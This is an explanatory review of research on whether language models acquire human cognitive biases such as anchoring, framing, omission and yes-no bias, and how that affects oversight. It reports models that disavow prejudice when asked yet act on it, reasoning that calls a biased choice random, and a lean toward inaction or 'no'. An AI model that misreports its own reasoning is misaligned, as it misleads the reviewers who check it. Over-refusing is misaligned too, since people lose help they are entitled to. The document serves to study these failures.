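# Do language models acquire human cognitive biases, and does this help or hurt oversight?

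## What a cognitive bias is, and how models are tested for one

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from human writing and then from human ratings of their answers. Since 2022, researchers have given them the questions psychologists use to study human error, and the models have often given the same wrong answers as people. For example, an irrelevant number in the prompt (the text a model receives) pulls the model's estimate towards it, and rewording the same options reverses the model's preference. For people who check a model's work or use its help to make decisions, human-like errors may be easier to foresee and catch because they are familiar, but people may also miss errors that they would make themselves.

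### Bias, noise and the need for a standard

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard such as logic, probability theory or consistent choice. Much of the field goes back to Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), which argued that people judge uncertain matters by a few shortcuts, or heuristics, that usually serve them well but sometimes lead to "severe and systematic errors". In one experiment, participants read short character sketches and judged how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the odds of "engineer" should be 5.44 times as high for the pool with more engineers, whatever the sketch contains, but participants gave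 practically the same answers for both pools.

We can see that error only because Bayes' rule gives a figure to compare with. For choices, economists use expected utility theory, under which a consistent person assigns a value to each outcome, weights it by its probability and takes the option with the highest total. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) judges language models' beliefs by Bayes' rule and their preferences by expected utility. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, counting only reproducible departures from an answer that one can compute. This makes scoring cleaner but excludes choices where no single answer is right.

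Bias is systematic error, which pushes answers in one direction, whereas noise is scatter. Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Suppose the true value is 100 and five answers come back as 108, 109, 110, 111 and 112. Their average is 10 too high and the scatter around that average contributes 2, so the mean squared error is 102, nearly all of it from bias. Answers of 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 have a mean squared error of 50, all of it from noise. The distinction matters to anyone checking the answers because a consistent bias helps them predict the next error. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, compares such a bias to a rifle team whose shots all land off target in the same place, where one would bet on the next shot landing too.

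### Anchoring, framing and the other biases

Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to shift towards an irrelevant or uninformative number seen beforehand. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, people judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below a given figure, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent after an anchor of 10 and 45 per cent after an anchor of 65 (recounted in Jones and Steinhardt, 2022, *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*).

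Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, turned this into a measuring procedure in 1995. A calibration group estimates a set of quantities with no anchor. The researchers then take the 15th and 85th percentiles of those guesses as the low and high anchors, so that both are extreme but still numbers that some people would offer unprompted. New participants judge whether the true value lies above or below one of the anchors, and then give their own estimate. The anchoring index summarises the outcome:

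anchoring index = (median estimate under the high anchor − median estimate under the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the United Nations question, this is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6, according to *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025). Someone who knows the answer scores 0, so the index depends on the questions as well as on who answers them.

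A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options in different words. Kahneman and Tversky published a widely used example in 1979. Suppose someone receives 1,000 dollars and then chooses between 500 more for sure and an even chance of 1,000 more or nothing. Most people take the sure 500. If they instead receive 2,000 dollars and choose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing, most people gamble.

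However, the two versions lead to the same final amounts. In both, the sure option leaves the person with 1,500, and the gamble leaves 1,000 or 2,000 with equal probability. Expected utility theory allows a cautious person to take the sure option both times and a bold one to gamble both times, but it rules out switching. Someone who takes the sure 500 in one version and gambles in the other has valued a certain 1,500 both above and below an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Because neither answer is a mistake by itself and only the pair is inconsistent, a test for framing always needs two versions of the question.

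Four more terms recur in this literature. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Automation bias is the tendency of whoever relies on a machine to accept its output and neglect evidence against it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the user seems to believe or want rather than what is accurate. Conformity is changing one's answer towards that of a group, whether of people or of other models. In Solomon Asch's classic test of conformity, a participant compares the lengths of lines after several actors have all given the same plainly wrong answer. Participants go along with the actors on a little over a third of such trials.

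### How a model comes to answer as it does

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a large body of text. For GPT-3, the OpenAI model used in most of the early bias studies, that text was hundreds of billions of words from the internet and books. The model is scored on how well it predicts the text, whether or not the text is true, so if people who write about a puzzle tend to get it wrong, the model learns that the wrong answer is more likely to come next. Huang and colleagues suggest that models may pick up the shortcuts in human reasoning along with the language. The text also includes psychology textbooks that describe the famous experiments and their results, which complicates testing models with those experiments.

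In a later stage, training on human feedback, a model is rewarded for answers that human raters prefer. A rater typically sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Since people cannot rate millions of answers, developers train a second model on the ratings and use it to score answers. Raters mostly prefer correct answers, but when they prefer an incorrect one, the model is rewarded for the incorrect answer.

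A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. The extra working might prevent some biased answers, because many classic test items have a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right one that takes longer to work out. For example, if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The quick answer is 100 minutes, but the right answer is 5. The evidence on anchoring is mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites two studies that found less anchoring in reasoning models and a third that found it persisted in stronger GPT models even when the prompt asked for step-by-step working.

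### Turning a test for people into a test for a model

The basic way to test a model for a bias is with paired prompts, two texts that are identical except for the suspected trigger. Researchers can give both prompts to the same model in separate sessions, with nothing carried over. Psychologists split their participants into groups because a person who has just answered a question under a low anchor cannot answer it afresh under a high one. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), researchers put a sentence about a slot machine, containing a high or a low number, before a factual question and compared the answers with those to a matched control prompt.

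Researchers usually need more than one answer to each version of a question, because most models choose their words partly at random and the same prompt can produce different numbers. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* put each question to each model 100 times under each anchor and compared the medians. Other studies turn the randomness off, which removes the variation between repeats but doesn't show whether a slightly different wording would have changed the result. Also, 100 answers from one model are not equivalent to a sample of 100 people. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tried to adapt a test in which participants state a preference and then guess how many others share it. People tend to guess too high, but the model's guesses were too low simply because its repeated answers were nearly unanimous, so Bose set the result aside as an artefact.

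The control version has to show how the model would have answered without the trigger, and whether responding to the trigger was a mistake. In Jhang's anchoring test, the model answers each question with no anchor, then with a high and a low number from a random generator, then with the same two numbers from a "reliable reference source". It is sensible for the model to move its estimate towards a number from a reliable source, but not towards a random one. Jhang also computes the anchoring index on a logarithmic scale, so that an estimate 50 per cent too high counts equally whether the quantity is a river's length or a city's population.

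Scoring also has to separate human-like errors from other errors. Bini and colleagues classify each response as rational, human-like (the irrational answer that most people give) or neither. If responses were scored only as right or wrong, a model that erred at random would appear to have human biases.

### The first tests, 2022 and 2023

In an early study from February 2022, Jones and Steinhardt mainly tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing computer code. Loosely borrowing the idea of framing, they placed an irrelevant piece of code, ending in a useless line, before each programming task. Codex solved 32.9 per cent of the tasks without the irrelevant code. With it, the success rate fell by between 22 and 31 percentage points, and Codex copied the useless line into its answer 81 per cent of the time on average. They also tested GPT-3 for anchoring, using 14 questions from Jacowitz and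 Kahneman. With anchors 50 per cent above or below the true answer, the estimate moved towards the anchor in 43 per cent of cases and away from it in 11 per cent, and about a third of the outputs were gibberish. The prompts stated each anchor as a true bound on the answer ("greater than 1000"), so some of the movement was arguably reasonable.

Binz and Schulz (2022) followed in June with a broader set of tests in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*. They gave GPT-3 twelve short problems from the psychological literature. It got six right, and its six errors were all ones that people commonly make, including its answer to the widget puzzle. On a separate set of gambles, it showed three of the six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had identified in 1979, including a framing effect.

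When Binz and Schulz altered the problems slightly, GPT-3's answers stopped resembling people's. In one logic puzzle, GPT-3 had correctly picked the cards A and 7 from the row A, K, 4, 7, which most people fail to do. When the same cards appeared in the order 4, 7, A, K, it picked A and K. A solver who understood the puzzle would give the same answer in either order. Binz and Schulz warned that GPT-3's training text probably included these problems or similar ones.

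The early results also conflicted. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports several human effects in GPT-3 but no anchoring, although Jones and Steinhardt had found some. A survey, *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), cites work in which the newer models ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided the intuitive errors that GPT-3 had made on puzzles like the one about widgets. These studies are now mainly of historical interest as evidence about models, though researchers still use their methods.

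### What "acquired a human bias" can mean

A claim that a model has acquired a human bias may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. It may mean that the model's errors go in the same direction as people's. A stronger claim is that the errors are also about the same size. It may instead mean that the same circumstances trigger the errors, so that the model errs in the cases where people do and not in others.

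Bose's experiments show how much they can differ. Bose ran each experiment in a textbook version and a version with invented content, and each prompt either named the psychological experiment or presented a routine task. The figures below are for gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model anyone can download.

| Test | People | Model, routine task | Model, experiment named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring index, known facts | about 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
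| Anchoring index, invented quantities | no separate figure | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing effect, textbook version | about 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Conformity, textbook version | about 0.37 | 0 | 0.83 |

The framing row gives the share choosing the sure option when the wording speaks of gains, minus the share choosing it when the wording speaks of losses. When told which experiment it was in, the model showed an effect in the same direction as people's and nearly the same size. People show the effect without being told, but the model did not. In the anchoring test, the model ignored the anchor when it knew the answer and nearly repeated it when the quantity was made up. People often half know an answer, and their estimates land in between. Bose acknowledges that the anchor is the only information available about an invented quantity, so using it may not be a bias. Most of these tests ran on a single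 model, and two Llama models from Meta barely conformed to the human pattern even with the experiment named, so the figures are more useful as a warning about method than as a description of models in general.

### Oversight, and the two questions

Oversight means that people or other models check a model's outputs in training, evaluation or use. It covers the rater who compares two answers during training, the tester who examines a model before release, the doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis, and a second model that inspects the first one's code. The reviewer is the person or model that judges whether an output is right.

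Researchers can test whether a model has acquired human biases by giving it paired prompts and comparing the results with human ones. To learn whether those biases help or hurt oversight, they also have to study the model's reviewer. Suppose a model gets 20 questions out of 100 wrong, and a reviewer working alone would also get 20 wrong. If both would give the same wrong answers to the same 20 questions, a reviewer who checks the model against their own answers catches none of its errors. If they would miss entirely different questions, the reviewer catches all 20. The model could get the same score on a bias test in both cases.

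## The view that models absorb human biases and exaggerate them

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) give the most pessimistic reading of the bias tests. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, they argue that bias in language models is covert, is larger than the human bias behind it, grows with each generation of models, and spreads to the people who use them.

On this view, the bias starts in the training text. Years before chatbots, researchers had found people's implicit associations, such as those between social groups and good or bad qualities, in the statistics of large bodies of writing. Developers hoped to deal with this by training models on human preferences, but the people who supplied those preferences have the same implicit biases. The training teaches a model to give the unbiased answer when asked directly, but leaves in place the biased associations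 that drive its decisions. People who work with the model then pick up its preferences, as participants did in a hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, and their decisions affect the text and feedback used to train the next model. If this is right, checking models gets harder over time because reviewers' judgement moves closer to the model's.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues reject the view that models only mirror their data and that cleaner data would therefore solve the problem. They say that studies typically find larger effects in models than in the people who wrote the data, and that some model biases have no source in the data at all. For example, models favour text written by models over text written by people, and they develop preferences among invented groups whose members are equally good. These examples suggest that cleaner data would not be enough, but they fit the paper's title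 poorly, because a bias with no source in human writing was not absorbed from people.

### Inaction and the answer "no"

Much of the evidence that models exaggerate human biases comes from moral decisions. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all from the 2024 generation. In the first of four experiments, described in Dolan's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025), the models and 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. The models thus showed a stronger form of what psychologists call omission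 bias, the human tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from failing to act.

People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant changing nothing.

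Another experiment used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Each question came in two opposite forms, one about doing something and one about not doing it, so a consistent judge would answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. 404 Media reports that the average difference between "yes" and "no" answers was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models, which leaned towards "no".

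Cheung told 404 Media that the lean towards "no" is a new bias that humans lack. In surveys, people tend to do the opposite and agree with whatever the question proposes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for that tendency in models and instead found a lean towards "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In the English questions, replacing neutral A and B options with "yes" and "no" raised the number of negative answers by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model.

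Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, with 1.35 million trials on twenty dilemmas. A model may answer "no" because it rejects the proposal, favours the word "no", or favours the place where "no" appears in the list of options. Huang separated these causes by switching "approve" with "oppose", reversing the order of the options, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning off had a yes-no effect of −0.91, of which the word accounted for −0.70 and the position for −0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna at its lowest reasoning setting had an effect of only −0.08, but with neutral labels it leaned towards the affirmative verdict by 0.42.

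Huang also let the models answer in their own words and had other models classify the decisions. Two families of classifier agreed on 99.3 per cent of the answers they both scored, and the decisions closely matched the models' separate ratings of each option. A good part of the yes-no effect therefore comes from forcing an answer into one word. This is a serious problem for automated checks that ask for a verdict, but probably a smaller one for a person reading a paragraph of advice. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already warned that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgements.

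Omission bias is closer to something people do. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend can end its suffering. One version asks whether the driver should tell the friend to go ahead, and the other asks whether the driver should stop a friend who is about to do it. Answering "no" to both means preferring inaction whatever happens to the deer. The share of pairs answered this way ranged from 6 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 per cent for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open Google model. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" to both versions in 23 per cent of pairs, so it leans towards intervening. Inaction is also always the answer "no", so a model that simply favours that word would get the same score as one that prefers inaction, a possibility that Huang's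 results make hard to ignore. No people took the test, so it can't show whether models exaggerate the human bias.

In their last experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found strong omission and yes-no biases in the one trained as a chatbot, but not in the one that had only been pretrained. This supports the charge that efforts to align models with human preferences cause bias, but it counts against the claim that models absorbed these particular biases from human text.

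### The yardstick for "exaggerated"

Medical studies allow a direct comparison between models and experts. For a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Wang and Redelmeier wrote ten short clinical cases, each in a neutral version and a version meant to trigger a known bias. They had GPT-4, a model from 2023, answer as 500 imaginary clinicians who differed in specialty, experience, gender and location. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that GPT-4 showed bias in nine of the ten cases. It recommended lung cancer surgery in 75 per cent of answers when the case gave survival rates and in 12 per cent when it gave the equivalent death rates. The gap was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 for doctors in earlier studies of a similar case. GPT-4 also rated a treatment inappropriate in 85 per cent of answers when the patient had done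 badly, and in none when the patient had done well.

But other results in the study count against this view. When GPT-4 interpreted a screening test, it almost never ignored how common the disease was, a mistake many doctors make. Gemini 1.0 Pro, the second model in the study, showed no framing effect in the surgery case, and some of its biases were the opposite of human ones.

Even the 63 points are hard to compare with the 34. Huang's paper contains a simple model of forced choice that helps explain why:

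probability of choosing an option = σ((θ ± m) ÷ s)

Here θ is how strongly the model favours the option on a separate rating scale, and m is how far the wording shifts that preference, up for one wording and down for the other. The width s sets how gradually a preference turns into a choice, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. If a model has no preference (θ = 0), m is 0.1 and s is 0.5, the two wordings give probabilities of 55 and 45 per cent of choosing the option, a gap of 10 points. If s is 0.1, the same shift in preference gives 73 and 27 per cent, a gap of 46 points. If the model clearly favours the option (θ = 0.5, with s still at 0.1), the gap falls below 2 points. Huang estimated values of s from 0.03 to 0.95 across models and settings.

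GPT-4's larger gap may therefore mean that the wording influenced it more than it influences doctors, or only that it switches more abruptly. Doctors also vary in ways that reduce their gap as a group, since some would recommend the operation under either wording and some under neither. The 500 imaginary clinicians were all GPT-4, and their invented backgrounds did not significantly affect how biased the answers were. Whatever the reason for the larger gap, advice that changes with the wording is bad for patients.

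The same problem applies to the largest effects reported in this literature. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) adapted a classic experiment on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. People who write an essay against their own view tend to move towards the essay's position, mainly if they believe they chose to write it. Lehr and colleagues had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then asked it to rate him on four seven-point questions, ignoring the essay and drawing on its broad knowledge. In the main study of 900 runs, they ordered the model to write a particular kind of essay in some prompts, and in others told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. Ratings after favourable and hostile essays differed by 3.2 standard deviations when the model was ordered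 and by 4.2 when it was told it could choose.

Lehr and colleagues rightly call these effects enormous by the standards of human research, but the effects are measured in standard deviations, so the same shift in ratings counts as a larger effect when answers vary less. Suppose an essay moves ratings by half a point. Among people with varied politics, whose ratings might have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that is an effect of 0.33. In a model whose repeated answers have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, it is an effect of 2.5. A comparison in points on the rating scale would be more informative.

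Researchers also dispute what moved the ratings. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first of the Putin studies three times, and in some runs the user supplied the essay. The ratings moved in the essay's direction whoever had written it, which is hard to explain as discomfort about one's own actions. Their experiments did not vary whether the model was offered a choice, so they do not explain why choice made the effect larger, though Cummins and colleagues point out that small changes in a prompt often have odd effects. Lehr and colleagues note that GPT-4o's ratings shifted a great deal even when it was ordered to write the essay, which is unusual in people. On either account, anyone relying on the model's ratings faces the same problem, because an essay earlier in the conversation can affect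 a later judgement even when the prompt says to disregard it.

### Judging others by a different rule

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models from 2024 and early 2025, for a double standard that a 2019 study by Cao and colleagues had found in people. Participants in that study used the fact that most pilots are men when they estimated who was the pilot, then disapproved of someone else who reasoned similarly about doctors. Vitali and Banaji gave each model both tasks in one session, separated by filler questions. In the second task, a "Person X" learns that a man and a woman have each performed surgery and says the man is more likely to be a doctor. The model rates that statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness.

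People gave median ratings of 3 to 4, GPT-4o gave 2 on every question, and Claude gave 1. Claude rated the statement 1 for fairness in all 840 sessions. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models show the same hypocrisy as people, but to a greater degree.

That conclusion needs Person X to be right, and by the models' own figures Person X was wrong. Under Bayes' rule, if everyone in question is either a doctor or a nurse, the chance that a person who performed surgery is a doctor is

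p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × n)

where p is the chance before we hear about the surgery, d is the share of doctors who perform surgery and n is the share of nurses who do. If d is 50 per cent and n is 5 per cent, a man who starts at 70 per cent ends at 96, and a woman who starts at 30 ends at 81. Person X then has a point. But when Vitali and Banaji asked the models for these shares in a separate study, the models put n at exactly zero in at least 99 per cent of trials. With n at zero, the result is 100 per cent for the man and the woman alike, whatever p is. A low rating for accuracy then follows from the models' own beliefs. People, who tended to think that some nurses perform surgery, were being less consistent.

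A pilot study better supports the charge of hypocrisy. It replaced the surgeon with a butcher carving a pig, a firefighter putting out a fire and a construction worker pouring concrete, activities that are less conclusive evidence of a person's job. People judged Person X less harshly in these cases, but both models still gave ratings well below the midpoint. The models seem to apply a rule against gender generalisations regardless of the case.

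### Counting biased answers in 45 models

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) is broader than the other studies. The researchers tested 45 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, for eight biases, including anchoring, framing and confirmation bias. They started with 220 scenarios developed with psychologists, filled in names and numbers in 25 ways, wrote each version at five levels of detail, and collected more than 2.8 million answers. A program sorted the answers into biased, unbiased and unrelated. The share of biased answers, averaged over the eight biases, ranged from 17.8 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba.

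The percentages lack a proper control, so they do not show that models are biased between a fifth and three fifths of the time. They include answers a model would have given without the trigger, and there is no human figure to compare them with. One question asks whether a casually dressed man or a formally dressed man is more likely to be a photographer, and also allows the answer that it could be either. A model choosing at random would look biased a third of the time, so some of the 57.3 per cent for the smallest model may reflect confusion rather than bias.

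The standard for what counts as biased is debatable in places. To illustrate one bias, Knipper and colleagues offer a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning 200 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 50. They count choosing the sure 100 as biased because the gamble is worth 150 on average, but a cautious person can make that choice without violating expected utility theory. In another illustration, one person wears overalls and the other a shirt and dress trousers. They count it as biased to guess that the second person is the therapist rather than the electrician, although clothes are weak evidence of someone's job.

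Rates like these also depend heavily on which questions researchers choose. Lee and colleagues kept only the scenarios on which five simulated moral philosophers took opposing sides. The eight models they tested gave double refusals on about 30 per cent of those scenarios, compared with 17 per cent of a random sample from the full pool. The figures from Knipper and colleagues are therefore more useful for comparing models on the same questions than for measuring how biased models are.

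### How a model can state one view and act on another

For oversight, the claim that models' bias is covert may matter more than how large the bias is, because a reviewer who asks a model whether it favours one group over another will get a reassuring answer. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans in positive terms when asked directly. But when the same models read identical content in either African American English or Standard American English, they were more likely to give speakers of African American English lower-status jobs, to convict them and to sentence them to death.

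Training could produce this. Raters mark down openly prejudiced answers, so the model learns to avoid them when a prompt names a group. But a rater has no reason to object to a suggestion that one applicant should work as a cleaner. The prejudice appears only when someone compares many suggestions, and raters see answers one or two at a time. The associations from pretraining can therefore survive wherever they don't lead to a visibly bad answer.

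Bai and colleagues looked for implicit biases by adapting the Implicit Association Test, which *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, describes as a basic tool for studying automatic associations in people. Their version asks a model to label each word in a list with one of two groups. According to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the score is calculated by finding the share of words in each of two categories that the model matches to the stereotypical group, adding the two shares and subtracting 1. If a model gives 8 of 10 career words to a man and 7 of 10 home words to a woman, the score is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1, or 0.5. A model with no association scores around 0. Models that showed little bias on direct questions showed consistent stereotypes on this test. The 2026 study repeated these tests with reasoning on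 and off and found that reasoning reduced the bias only in some cases.

Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal the bias either. In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), models that were supposed to choose an activity at random chose the one they favoured too often. If a share b of the choices is biased and the rest are fair coin flips, the favoured activity comes up with probability b + (1 − b) ÷ 2, so a model that picks it 80 per cent of the time is biased in 60 per cent of its choices. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned this bias, and described the choice as random or as the best the model could do.

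The gap can also run in the other direction, with a model expressing disapproval that barely affects its decisions. When Vitali and Banaji gave the models imaginary money to share, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave Person X nothing and gave 15 cents to someone who said that the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o had rated Person X poorly but still gave Person X 14 cents, compared with 15 cents for the other person. In either direction, what a model says about its values is a poor guide to its decisions, and a reviewer learns more by changing one detail of a case and comparing the outcomes.

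### Whether the biases are growing

Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite five papers to support their claim that many biases increase with each generation. All five are about how models judge people or groups: two on the gap between explicit and implicit social bias, one on dialect, one on judging character from faces, and one on preferences among invented groups. None covers anchoring, framing or the other reasoning errors that make up most of the human bias literature.

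For those errors, however, the evidence suggests that larger models are less biased. In all three model families that Lee and colleagues compared, the larger model showed less omission bias. The share of double refusals fell from 49 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 11 per cent in the 70-billion one. Knipper and colleagues found that the biased share fell from 57 per cent in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 31 per cent in the largest. These comparisons are mostly between models of the same generation, so they are weak evidence about whether newer models are less biased.

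Huang comes closer to testing change over time, since the ten models include several releases from the same companies. The yes-no effects did not steadily grow or shrink with release date or scale. Some of the newest models leaned most strongly towards the affirmative verdict, while Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had only small effects of every kind.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues want a public registry of model biases that uses the same indirect tests for every model. They also want developers to keep old models available to researchers. If the registry included anchoring and framing, researchers could check whether the group's claim about growth in social bias also holds for these biases.

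## The view that the likeness is partial and depends on the task

Bini and colleagues compared older and newer models on classic psychology questions. Newer and larger models answered more like people on questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, but more correctly on questions about beliefs, such as how to weigh evidence. If this holds in general, whether a model has human biases depends on the task.

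### Preferences and beliefs

Bini and colleagues put 16 questions to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024, asking each model every question 100 times. They chose a large model, a smaller relative and a predecessor from each of four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama). The six preference questions test, for example, whether someone prefers known odds to unknown ones, or is impatient about a delay that starts today but not about an equal delay next year. The ten belief questions test for errors such as trusting a small sample as much as a large one, or thinking that tails is due after a run of heads.

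Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model of the next generation, did so on three, and the large Claude 3 Opus on four. On the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly right on two, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten.

| Model | Preference questions answered mostly like people (of 6) | Belief questions answered mostly rationally (of 10) |
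|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Across the four families, the large newer models were 27 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to give human-like answers to preference questions, and 41 points more likely to give rational answers to belief questions. The effect of size was less clear. Large models were 33 points less likely than small ones to answer preference questions rationally, but the corresponding increase in human-like answers was not statistically significant, so some of the difference came from answers that were neither rational nor human-like.

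There are only six preference questions, and the scoring is stricter than the expected utility theory behind it. In the question with 1,000 and 2,000 dollars, a model that gambles both times is consistent under the theory, but Bini and colleagues count only the cautious pair of answers as rational. The strict scoring probably makes little difference here, because three of the four large models gave the inconsistent human pair every time, even though both versions were in the same prompt and could have been compared.

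### Forecasts and stock charts

Two longer tasks test whether the split extends beyond textbook questions. The first uses random series in which each value depends partly on the one before:

next value = μ + ρ × current value + random shock

Here μ is a constant and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the persistence of the series. If μ is 0, ρ is 0.2 and the current value is 50, the best forecast is 10. People tend to forecast as if ρ were higher than it is, especially when ρ is low. Someone who treats ρ as 0.6 would forecast 30.

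Bini and colleagues showed six models charts of 40 past values, asked for forecasts, and calculated the persistence that the forecasts implied. The implied persistence was close to the true persistence for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but too high for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, as it is for people. Bini and colleagues attribute the difference to model size. This is doubtful for GPT-4o, which is newer than GPT-4, scores slightly higher on a standard knowledge test, and has no parameter count in their table.

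The large models did worse at forecasting five steps ahead. The best five-step forecast is the current value multiplied by ρ five times, so if ρ is 0.6, a value of 50 should shrink to about 4. The large models' forecasts stayed too close to the current value, as people's forecasts do. Telling the models what kind of process produced the series made even their one-step forecasts more biased, although the same information makes no difference to people.

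In the second task, the models saw price charts for 1,000 stocks and decided how much of an endowment to invest in each. People invest more when the most eye-catching parts of a chart show gains, although expected utility theory gives no reason to. Bini and colleagues report that large models' investments depended more on this visual salience than small models' did. But in the small models the relationship was negative or near zero. Adding the reported coefficients gives slopes of about −0.002 for GPT-4, −0.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.017 for Claude 3 Opus, so by this measure only the Claude model favoured the same stocks as people. The task therefore supports human-like preferences less strongly than the comparison between large and small models suggests.

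### Telling a model to be rational

If a model's preferences are human-like only by default, an instruction might change them. Bini and colleagues added a sentence asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. This raised the share of rational answers by an average of 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 on belief questions across the twelve models. Asking the model to think as an ordinary retail investor lowered the rational share on preference questions by 3.9 points and had no clear effect on belief questions.

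Longer instructions did not help. On three questions about gains, losses and small probabilities, a four-step recipe for calculating expected utility worked no better than the single sentence. A summary of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 findings, with a warning against the mistakes it described, reduced rational answers by 29 points. Bini and colleagues suggest information overload as the cause. Another explanation is that a model may reproduce the human behavior a prompt describes, even when the prompt warns against it. Bose's experiments point to this, since gpt-oss-120B showed a clear framing effect only when the prompt named the experiment.

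### The dispute over anchoring

Anchoring is a belief error, so it should fade as models improve. Bini and colleagues asked only one anchoring question, and the results don't settle whether it does. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were unaffected in all 100 trials, Llama 3 70B followed the anchor in all 100, and Claude 3 Opus followed it in 57. Larger studies disagree about whether stronger models, and reasoning models in particular, are less affected by anchors.

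*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* tested 11 models on 100 questions and counted how many questions produced a sizeable and statistically significant shift. The two reasoning models had the lowest shares, 22 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 25 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, while the smallest model had about 60 per cent. But GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had 27 per cent. On the 60 questions where the model first judged whether the answer was above or below the anchor, DeepSeek-R1 was anchored on 19 and GPT-4o on 22. On questions that followed an irrelevant number, GPT-4o did slightly better than DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3 answered each of the 60 above-or-below questions 30 times instead of 100, which makes a shift harder to detect.

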